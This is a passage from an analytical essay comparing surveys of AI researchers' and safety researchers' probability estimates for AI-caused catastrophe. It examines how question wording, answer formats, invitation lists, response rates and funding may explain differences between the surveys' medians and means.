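Bensinger asked respondents whether they had done a lot of technical safety research, a lot of work on governance or strategy, or both. His published breakdown covers those who named one of five research organisations as their employer. Of the 15 technical researchers in this group, 10 gave more than a 10% chance on question 1. When he added the four people who worked only on governance or strategy, the total was 11 out of 19, so only one of those four gave more than 10%. Four people are far too few to show a difference between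 the two kinds of work.

One result surprised Bensinger, who had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations would give a similar claim a probability of more than 10%. The actual share was 58%. He thought that opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that his prediction may have been wrong.

Differences between employers were much larger. On question 2, the five respondents from MIRI had a median of 70%. The median was 26% both among respondents from OpenAI and among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. The 17 people who did not name an employer had a median of 35%. With only 44 answers, a few people from one unusually pessimistic organisation can noticeably raise the overall figures, especially the mean.

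In the 2026 survey, leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). Differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Here, AGI means AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The leaders' risk estimates varied widely even though they largely agreed about when AGI would arrive. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

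In the 2021 survey, a respondent at the bottom of the range answered about 2% on both questions, despite thinking AGI about 94% likely. The most pessimistic respondent answered 98% and 96%, and expected deployers to get "instant death" instead of whatever they had intended. Since the first respondent also expected AGI, most of the gap between their answers must come from beliefs about how AGI would behave or how well people would handle it.

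### Surveys of attitudes

Two other surveys asked respondents how strongly they agreed with statements. For one of them, the company AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in 2024. It found nearly all of them by posting on two online forums, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible person who took part. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived.

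AE Studio also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that most other alignment researchers did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment in time. Safety researchers may therefore think their field is gloomier than it is. This matters for surveys that ask for probabilities, because respondents who are unsure may lean towards what they take to be the expert view. However, most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, so their opinions may differ from those of senior researchers.

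In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about ten of whom were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. They averaged 1.3 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly.

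These scores confirm that safety researchers take the danger seriously, but they are as hard to convert into probabilities as the language researchers' answers about what is "plausible". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 5% could strongly disagree that the risks are overstated, because most people act as though the chance were zero.

### How much do safety researchers disagree?

The medians range from 10% to 30%, an odds ratio of about 3.9. The means are closer together, ranging from 23% to about 40%, an odds ratio of about 2.2. In all three surveys the mean is well above the median, so quoting the 10% median from 2020 beside the 34% mean from 2026 would misleadingly suggest that concern had more than tripled.

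The surveys do not show a steady rise in concern either. The big jump came between August 2020 and May 2021, too short a time for the whole field to have changed its mind by that much. The 2020 question also covered more kinds of disaster, which should have made the estimates higher that year. The 2020 medians were a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that, if one happened, AI systems with the wrong goals would be the cause. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of that kind of catastrophe at about 5%. The median for Bensinger's second question, which covered roughly the same risk, was 30%. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain most of the gap. AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2026, yet the 2026 median falls between Bensinger's two.

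Answers vary far more between individuals than between surveys. Among the leaders in 2026, a quarter gave 14% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more. The odds at 50% are about 6.1 times the odds at 14%, which is close to the odds ratio of 6.3 between the leaders' median and ESPAI's. Two fairly ordinary safety leaders can therefore disagree about as much as a typical leader and a typical machine learning researcher. In Bensinger's survey, the odds at the highest answer were more than 2,000 times the odds at the lowest.

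Individual researchers are also unsure of their own estimates. In the 2020 survey, respondents rated their confidence from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), and the median was 2. Social pressure may also have affected some answers. One participant later recalled answering 65% where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, despite worrying that the higher number would make them or the field look strange.

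None of the 59 leaders gave less than 5%, whereas 42% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave less than 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. The questions differ, and the leaders' question includes causes other than AI. Even so, people who think the danger is negligible make up a large part of the machine learning field but seem to be almost absent from meetings like the summit.

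## How much of the gap comes from the wording of the questions?

Wording can affect answers in two ways. Two questions may describe different events, to which a person with consistent beliefs should give different probabilities. Or they may describe the same event but get different answers because one question brings a particular danger to mind or makes some numbers look more normal. The surveys of extinction risk contain examples of both.

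### The questions side by side

| Question | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, long-run impact | "Extremely bad", with human extinction as the example | HLMI | None | HLMI will exist | 5% |
| ESPAI, main | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | None | 5% |
| ESPAI, loss of control | Same as main | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | None | 10% |
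| ESPAI, 100-year | Same as main | Future AI advances | 100 years | None | 5% |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, including survival far short of humanity's potential | AI, directly or as a contributing factor | None | None | 10% |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Same | Same | 50 years | None | 5% |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Same | Same | None | No further help from three movements | 25% |
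| Bensinger, question 1 | Future's value drastically less than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | None | None | 20% |
| Bensinger, question 2 | Same | AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted or intended | None | None | 30% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | None | 25% |

ESPAI's main question covers fewer outcomes than Bensinger's questions but more causes. It asks about human extinction or something about as bad for humanity, while Bensinger's outcome could include a comfortable civilisation that lasts for millions of years but achieves only a small part of what it might have. ESPAI's question counts disasters caused by any advance in AI, including one that a dictator used exactly as its developers intended. Bensinger's question 2 leaves out disasters in which AI systems obey the people who deploy them, and his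 question 1 leaves out anything that more technical research could not have prevented.

These differences have opposite effects on the answers. Suppose a researcher gives a 4% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals kill or permanently subjugate everyone, a 3% chance that people use obedient AI systems to do the same, and a further 8% chance that AI systems with slightly wrong goals lead a comfortable civilisation to waste most of its potential. She should answer 7% (4% + 3%) to ESPAI's main question and 12% (4% + 8%) to Bensinger's second. If she gave the wasteful future only a 1% chance, her answer to Bensinger would fall to 5%, below her answer to ESPAI.

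The 2020 question is at least as broad as ESPAI's main question in nearly every respect, so people with consistent beliefs should give it an equal or higher probability. The 2026 question covers causes other than AI, which should raise the answers, but it stops at 2100, which should lower them.

### How respondents interpreted the outcomes

One of Bensinger's respondents, who answered 20% to both questions, found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing. The phrase could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still, or one in which humanity destroys itself. The respondent tried to choose a number between the answers these two readings would give, and would have given a lower one if only the second reading counted.

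Some readers of the results similarly asked whether losing 5% of the future's value would count, or only losing 90%. Bensinger replied that every respondent could see the survey's title, which made clear that the subject was existential risk. But he agreed he would probably name a percentage if he ran the survey again.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* includes remarks from four people who gave a second number for a different interpretation:

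| Question | Answer given | Answer under the other interpretation | The other interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | About 15% | Leaves out futures that fall short only because AI never becomes capable enough |
| 2 | 56% | 38% | Takes the deployers' intentions literally, even if those intentions are bad for the world |
| 2 | 96% | About 85% | Does not count a disaster as unintended if the deployers never cared about the result |
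| 1 | 15% | About 30% | Has the safety researchers build the first AGI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint |

The respondent who answered 50% reasoned that humanity may need advanced AI to reach the best possible futures. If so, a world that never develops it would fall drastically short, which the respondent counted as a "yes". That outcome would not count under ESPAI's wording, because no advance in AI would have caused a disaster. The odds at 50% are 5.7 times the odds at 15%, so one person's interpretation made nearly as much difference as the gap between the safety leaders' median and ESPAI's.

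All three alternative answers to question 2 are lower than the originals, which suggests that a narrower question would have produced a median below 30%. It is hard to tell how far below. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to leave comments, and the median would fall only if people near the middle also changed their answers.

The 2026 question resembles ESPAI's more closely. Both count disempowerment as well as extinction, so the fact that one safety leader put extinction itself below 10% does not show a difference between the surveys. However, ESPAI counts disempowerment only if it is "similarly permanent and severe", while the 2026 question requires only that it be permanent. The same leader remarked that a future in which humans had lost power might not be bad. Suppose someone with this view gives 8% to extinction, 7% to disempowerment that is about as bad,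 and 10% to permanent but pleasant disempowerment. They would answer 25% to the 2026 question and 15% to ESPAI's, which is a 1.9-fold difference in odds.

Other leaders used a stricter definition. One counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which is close to ESPAI's meaning. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

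ESPAI's wording has this problem too. AI Impacts acknowledges that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does, so a respondent who focuses on "extinction" may overlook dangers covered by the rest of the sentence.

### An experiment on wording within ESPAI

ESPAI's three extinction questions allow a cleaner comparison than questions from different surveys, because the software assigned them at random.

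The median answer was 10% for the question about loss of control and 5% for the main question, even though the main question covers every danger from AI, including loss of control. A named cause may be easier to imagine than "future AI advances", which tends to make a danger seem more likely. Sandberg and Bostrom warned about a similar effect, unpacking bias, in 2008.

The doubling of the median makes the effect of the wording look much larger than it was. The share of respondents answering 10% or more rose only from 47% on the main question to 51% on the question about loss of control. Because answers cluster at round numbers, pushing that share past half was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

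The 100-year deadline reduced the share answering 10% or more from 47% to 41%, a larger change than naming a cause produced. The median stayed at 5% because the middle respondent was still in the group that gave that answer. Comparing only the medians would therefore greatly overstate the effect of naming a cause relative to that of the deadline.

Judged by the means, which give a better idea of the size of these effects, naming loss of control multiplied the odds by about 1.2 and removing the deadline by about 1.1. Even if naming loss of control had no effect, the shares answering 10% or more in groups of these sizes would differ by at least four percentage points about one time in ten. But the question naming loss of control also had the higher median and mean in 2022, so a small real effect is more likely than chance.

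The format of the question may matter more than the exact words. In 2023, the mean answer to the main extinction question, which asked for a single number, was 16.2%. When respondents split probability among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, or about half the odds. The second figure should have been higher, because "extremely bad" outcomes would seem to include nearly everything in the main extinction question, and the five-way question also assumed that HLMI will exist.

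One possible reason is that people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the other four, whereas a question that names only extinction draws their attention to it. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since the extinction questions came at the end, after many respondents had considered other dangers from AI. But the effect was not stable. In 2022 the two means were 14% and 15.7%, and the odds differed by a factor of only 1.1.

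Wording had a much larger effect on the answers to ESPAI's questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked half of the 2023 respondents how likely HLMI was by certain dates, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second within 17. The team also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The forecast year for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

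Some changes in wording made no difference. Respondents were just as likely to favor giving safety research higher priority when the team added research on biased AI systems to the list of examples. Wording seems to affect researchers' answers most when they have to give a number for an unfamiliar event.

### Why did safety researchers answer so differently in 2020 and 2021?

The 2020 survey of safety researchers covered more causes than Bensinger's second question in 2021, so its answers should have been higher if the two groups held the same beliefs and interpreted the outcomes the same way. But its median was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's question, an odds ratio of 3.9. The organisers of both surveys and several commenters have suggested explanations.

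One of the 2020 organisers thought that "existential catastrophe" and a future "drastically less" valuable than possible were meant to be nearly the same thing, but that the second wording sounds more likely. He also suspected that some 2020 respondents had overlooked the definition and thought only of extinction. Other answers in that survey are some evidence against this. When told to assume that a catastrophe had occurred, respondents gave a median probability of at least 10% to a scenario in which humans survive but permanently lose some of their influence over the future. That answer would make little sense for people who equated catastrophe with extinction, although reading the scenario may have reminded them of the broader meaning.

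Bensinger pointed to the answer format. His respondents could type any number, while those in 2020 chose from a list of 33 probabilities that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which he thought made low answers look more normal. He also had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see options as high as 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much. The list could well have lowered some answers, but its middle option was 20%, so an unsure respondent who picked something near the middle would have answered above the actual median.

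The mean was 23% in 2020 and about 40% for Bensinger's second question, and chance is a poor explanation for most of that 17-point difference. Among the safety leaders in 2026, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, was 24 percentage points. If answers varied about as much in the earlier surveys, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5 points between the means of groups of 75 and 44 people.

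Respondents' employers explain some of the difference. MIRI, whose staff gave very high estimates, accounted for 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in 2020. But even without MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer, the median for question 2 was 26%.

Another suggestion was that researchers understate their fears when others might learn their answers. This would explain why public estimates are lower than anonymous ones, but the 2020 survey was anonymous too. Social pressure might instead have raised the answers in 2021. Bensinger warned that respondents may have known he considered the risk high, since some had probably followed an online discussion in which he said so. He removed respondents' names before publishing the answers, so at least some people had told him who they were. One commenter accepted that this could have had an effect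 but doubted it could be so large.

The gap most plausibly comes from a combination of a broader-sounding outcome, a different answer format and a more worried group of respondents. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two questions, so there is no way to measure how much each factor contributed. The odds ratio of 3.9 is evidence that two reasonable surveys of much the same field can produce medians further apart than 5% and 10%, but it is not an estimate of the effect of wording.

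### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest wording effect comes from a survey of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters estimated threats to humanity. The team also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

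In a follow-up survey, the team first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of about 600,000.

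The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The examples may have made tiny probabilities seem normal. The format may also have had an effect, because people often see percentages used for elections and "1 in X" used for lotteries. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed separating the two explanations by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as "1 in X", such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

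The public's answers also vary between surveys that ask for percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people in the US about extinction from AI by 2100 and found a median of around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The odds at 15% are more than eight times those at the college graduates' 2%. The samples were different, so wording may not be the main reason for this difference.

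If AI researchers responded to "1 in X" as the college graduates did, both groups' published estimates would be almost meaningless. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, thought experts were probably less susceptible because most had already formed views about the risks. A commenter replied that the effect could be much weaker in experts and still be enormous. For example, if ESPAI's median fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would be 1 in 20,000 instead of 5%.

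AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its respondents wrote "5%" when they meant something tiny:

- A person who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities.
- Karger's team seems to be the only one to have observed the effect, and it isn't clear that the answers it obtained with "1 in X" were more reliable than the percentages.
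- If thinking about rare events sharply reduced people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should give lower numbers, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. The college graduates' median for extinction from all causes was exactly 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. They probably had no settled estimate and formed one partly in response to the question, rather than rounding up a tiny number. The fourth reason is also inconclusive, since people may think about AI risk more because they already find it worrying. But the wide spread of high answers is good evidence that many researchers think the risk is substantial. Grace and colleagues add that quantitative training may make researchers less susceptible to wording effects.

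The 2020 survey of safety researchers provides another reason for doubt. Its answer options began with 0.0001% (1 in a million), 0.001% and 0.01%, so respondents saw several tiny probabilities before they reached 1%, but their median was still 10%. The survey did not repeat the experiment by Karger and colleagues, because its options were percentages and included no examples of rare events. Still, the result suggests that showing safety researchers tiny probabilities is not enough to make them choose one.

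### How large a gap could wording produce?

The table below shows how much the odds differed between pairs of questions. Only the first two rows come from random assignment. In the next three, largely the same people answered both questions, and in the last row, different groups answered the two questions.

| Difference between the questions | Odds ratio, medians | Odds ratio, means |
|---|---|---|
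| ESPAI 2023: loss of control instead of any AI advance | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| ESPAI 2023: no deadline instead of 100 years | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| ESPAI 2023: one number for extinction instead of a five-way split | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Safety researchers, 2020: no deadline instead of 50 years | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Safety researchers, 2020: no further help from three movements | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Bensinger's question 2 instead of the 2020 question | 3.9 | 2.2 |

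Differences in wording like those between the main surveys could plausibly change the estimated odds by a factor of about two. That would be enough to explain the smallest gap, between ESPAI's median of 5% and the median of 10% from safety researchers in 2020, which has an odds ratio of 2.1. The 2020 question was broader, so it would be expected to produce higher estimates.

Wording is less likely to explain the larger gaps. If the broader outcome in Bensinger's survey doubled the odds, medians of 20% and 30% would correspond to about 11% and 18% on a question like ESPAI's. That correction may be too large, because his narrower causes should have lowered the answers. The same correction would reduce the safety leaders' 25% to about 14%, still nearly three times ESPAI's median. Wording could account for the leaders' whole odds ratio of 6.3 only if its effect were three times as large as any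 difference between ESPAI's randomly assigned questions.

The leaders' question also differs from ESPAI's in two ways that partly cancel out. It includes causes besides AI, which raises the estimates, and it has a deadline of 2100, which lowers them. If nuclear war, pandemics and other non-AI causes accounted for 3 of the leaders' 25 percentage points, removing them would leave 22% and reduce the odds ratio with ESPAI from 6.3 to 5.4. In the 2020 survey, safety researchers gave about twice the odds with no deadline as they did for the next 50 years. But by 2026 the leaders expected AGI so soon that a deadline of 2100 probably excluded much less of the risk.

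Asking for answers as "1 in X" could have a far larger effect than any of these, but it would not necessarily bring the two groups' estimates closer together. If people with settled views are harder to influence, safety researchers would probably change their answers less than machine learning researchers, many of whom have given the subject little thought. Both medians would fall, but the machine learning researchers' median would fall further, so the odds ratio between them would grow.

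## Who was invited, and who answered?

Differences in wording could explain the smallest gap between the two groups' medians, but probably not the larger ones. Part of the remaining difference may come from how the organisers found people to invite and which of them replied.

### Published authors and invited colleagues

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed an invitation to every author who had published at any of six venues and whose address it could find, regardless of their opinions about AI risk. Grace and colleagues report that about 8% of the messages bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses.

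The safety surveys had no such rule. Their organisers had to decide which organisations belonged to the field, and sometimes relied on staff at those organisations to decide which of their colleagues did.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of the authors at two conferences | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
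| ESPAI 2023 | All authors at six venues whom the team could reach | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Researchers at about a dozen organisations, and some independent ones | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Researchers at six organisations, and people who had recently left OpenAI | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Attendees of one summit | Not reported | 59 | Unknown |

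Bensinger's total is approximate because he contacted only MIRI's research team and the people who had left OpenAI himself, while representatives passed the survey on at the other organisations. According to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one representative estimated the number of recipients from memory and another deliberately shared the survey widely. At OpenAI, a colleague posted it in a channel with 85 members and asked people to reply only if they worked on long-term AI topics.

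"AI safety researcher" also meant different things in different surveys. Bensinger had planned to invite only technical researchers, but on a colleague's advice he added people who worked on strategy and forecasting, and staff at the funder Open Philanthropy. Four organisations were on both his list and the 2020 list. The 2020 list also included several centres that study governance or global risks, and Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, while Bensinger's also included OpenAI and DeepMind. In the comments under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he guessed that the 2020 list included more people who had carefully estimated the risk but specialised in something else, such as biosecurity. He thought his own list included more people who worked on alignment but had spent little time forecasting the risk.

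Some people belong to both groups. A safety researcher at Mila who published at NeurIPS could have received both ESPAI and the 2020 safety survey, and AI Impacts itself was one of the organisations on the 2020 list. This overlap has little effect on ESPAI's median. At most about 10% of the 2023 respondents were safety researchers. Even if all of them gave high answers to the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, removing them would only shift the median to the answer now at about the 45th percentile. Since 42% of respondents answered below 5%, the median would still be 5%.

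Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American that ESPAI's list left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Many critics of the focus on extinction think it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. If authors at the ethics conferences share that view, adding them would probably lower ESPAI's median, though there may be too few of them to change it much.

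### One question, four lists

An older survey shows how much the choice of list can matter. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the answers of four groups they contacted between November 2012 and May 2013. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, a format ESPAI later used. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI less strictly than ESPAI did, as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

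| Group | Invitations | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29% | 8% |

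The odds at 24% are 3.6 times the odds at 8%, although the groups saw identical wording and answered within about six months of each other. The mean for the most cited authors was close to the 9% that ESPAI found in 2023. The mean for all four groups was 18%, but more than two-thirds of the answers came from the conferences, so that figure reflects the mix of groups more than the views of AI researchers in general.

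Few people at the AGI conferences were safety specialists. Most did technical work, but they differed from others in the field in believing that it should return to the goal of general AI. Participants in the philosophy conference were often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy, yet their mean estimate was also more than twice that of the most cited authors. People who attend events about the long-term future of AI may give high estimates whether or not they work on safety. Members of the public who chose to attend the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median of around 50%, higher than the median in any of the safety surveys.

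The response rates also differed because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was writing to them. Most people in the other two groups probably did not. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which could have put off people who thought the subject silly. Some of the difference in means may therefore come from who replied rather than who was invited.

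### The objection to the 2026 summit

The 2026 survey of safety leaders had the narrowest invitation list. A commenter under the published results objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with one cluster of views. The commenter associated this cluster with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that it represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The commenter also described an echo chamber in which attendees read memos by prominent members of the cluster, answered a survey on the same topics, and then appeared in the results as the field's leaders.

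The organiser who replied said the description of the group was fair for an event about existential risk, and agreed that some people had answered after reading the memos. But attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and the organiser thought many people had formed their views earlier or answered before reading anything.

The complaint about memos applies mainly to the questions on spending, because the disputed memos argued for more work on preventing humans from using AI to seize power. The complaint about invitations also applies to the 25% median. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. More people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, and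 more academics would probably have lowered it, so it is hard to say whether the guest list raised or lowered it overall.

The published figures cover only attendees who agreed to share their answers, which the organisers acknowledged as an additional source of bias.

### What a response rate can guarantee

Non-response bias arises when the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, 75 of 135 people answered. Suppose nothing is known about the other 60. If all 135 had answered, the median would have been the 68th-lowest value.

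- If all 60 missing answers were lower than every answer received, they would fill the first 60 places. The 68th value would then be the 8th lowest answer received.
- If all 60 were higher than every answer received, they would fill the last 60 places. The 68th value would then be the 68th lowest answer received.

The median of everyone invited must therefore lie between the 8th and the 68th of the 75 answers, or between about the 11th and 91st percentiles. This range is wide, but it holds no matter what the people who didn't respond would have answered.

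When fewer than half of the people invited reply, their answers put no limit on the median for the whole group. Bensinger invited about 117 people and received 44 answers. If the other 73 had all answered 0%, the median would have been 0%, and if they had all answered 100%, it would have been 100%. The same is true of ESPAI, where 15,681 people with working addresses did not take part in 2023.

Limits on the share of invitees who gave 10% or more are more informative. In 2020, at least 38 respondents gave existential catastrophe a chance of 10% or more, so at least 28% of everyone invited held that view. On ESPAI's main extinction question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, but only 15% of those contacted took part, so the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

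With thousands of answers, ESPAI's median is unlikely to be far off by chance, but if worried people are more likely to reply, a larger sample collected in the same way will have the same bias. A high response rate also doesn't make up for a narrow invitation list. If everyone at the 2026 summit had answered, the result would still describe only those attendees.

ESPAI's response rate was ordinary for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), lilly, rejected this defence, objecting that some leading medical journals expect more than 60%. No known response rate for a survey of either group meets that standard.

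### ESPAI's checks on who replied

AI Impacts did more than the other organisers to check whether its respondents were typical. For the 2023 survey, the team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median as academics on extinction |
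| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | Those with first degrees from Asia had a median of 10% on extinction |

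Mitchell had suggested that the survey would attract junior people with less email to answer, and the citation figures support her. But seniority hardly affected the estimates. Women made up only about a tenth of either sample, so their absence could not have changed the overall result much. The shortage of people from Asia probably made ESPAI's estimates slightly too low. Another commenter, Joshua Blake, wanted the team to weight the answers to correct for such imbalances, but expected this to make little difference.

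These checks compare only people's jobs, locations and careers, because the team could not look up the opinions of people who didn't reply. Two senior academics in Europe might look identical in the data even if one filled in the survey out of concern about AI and the other deleted the email because the subject seemed absurd.

Some people may also have started the survey and left because they disliked the questions. This was rare in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which everyone who left or skipped the extinction question was among the least concerned. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, so its worst-case median would be the answer at about the 31st percentile of those who finished, which could well be below 5%. But the 2023 survey produced the same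 medians with far fewer people leaving, so dropout probably did not distort the 2022 results much.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 would have given an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5% chance, adding them would raise the share of respondents below 5% from 42% to about 51%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. That is an extreme assumption, because many may have left for lack of time.

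### Funding, framing and familiar names

Several critics in Scientific American thought the survey's origins had affected its results. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and journalist who studies the effective altruism movement's campaigns on AI, said that some people in the field were uncomfortable with the movement's influence. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it.

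Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. She also thought at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider extinction a serious possibility. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she thought it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that while secretly trying to create the same bias.

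Her reply answers the charge of deliberate distortion better than the concern about framing. People who worry about extinction may unintentionally write questions that make it seem more likely, and the funding can't show whether this happened. The experiments with wording are better evidence. They suggest that a question that singles out extinction may produce higher estimates than one that lists it among other outcomes. If so, the critics' objection implies that ESPAI's figures are too high and that the real gap between machine learning researchers and safety researchers is wider than it looks.

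The names on the invitation could have influenced who replied. The email didn't mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. Response rates before reminders were 8% or 9% for all the logos she tested, and the affiliations made no consistent difference. She describes this as an informal trial rather than a careful experiment, but if MIRI's name had strongly attracted worried researchers, the response rates would probably have shown it.

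The same concerns apply with more force to the safety surveys. Open Philanthropy, whose funding of ESPAI drew criticism, had staff among those invited to both the 2020 and 2021 surveys, and many respondents were the organisers' colleagues or acquaintances. Bensinger warned that his employment at MIRI might have affected the results, and that respondents might have anchored on his published views. He checked whether MIRI's staff had been especially likely to reply. They received about 15% of the invitations and made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference of roughly one person. His influence on the answers is harder to check, but if it had any effect, it probably raised the estimates.

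### How strong would the bias have to be?

The worst cases assume that everyone who stayed silent held the same extreme view, so it is more useful to ask how much people's opinions would have to affect their chance of replying. In the discussion under Grace's post, a commenter named lilly suspected that many researchers who were unconcerned about AI had ignored the survey. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, a survey finding that 40% of people gave at least a 10% chance of disaster would correspond to a true figure of about 20%.

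The general rule is simple when expressed in odds:

odds of concern among respondents = r × odds of concern among everyone invited

Here r is the response rate of concerned people divided by that of everyone else. Christiano thought an r of 2 or 3 was implausible for an invitation about "progress in AI". The biggest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were only about 1.5-fold. He therefore thought a reported 40% might really be from 30% to 50%.

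An effect of that size would matter for the 5% median. On the question about long-run impact, 58% of ESPAI respondents gave at least 5%. If they were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as people who would have given less, the true median would be below 5%. Most of the known reasons for non-response suggest that people with lower estimates were less likely to respond. Grace thinks safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and Dietterich, a critic, did not take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and 2 of the 12 who used it objected to the research's possible effects, such as encouraging a slowdown in AI or drawing attention from other problems. But respondents who had thought little about the subject, and so had little reason to take part out of concern, also gave a median of 5%.

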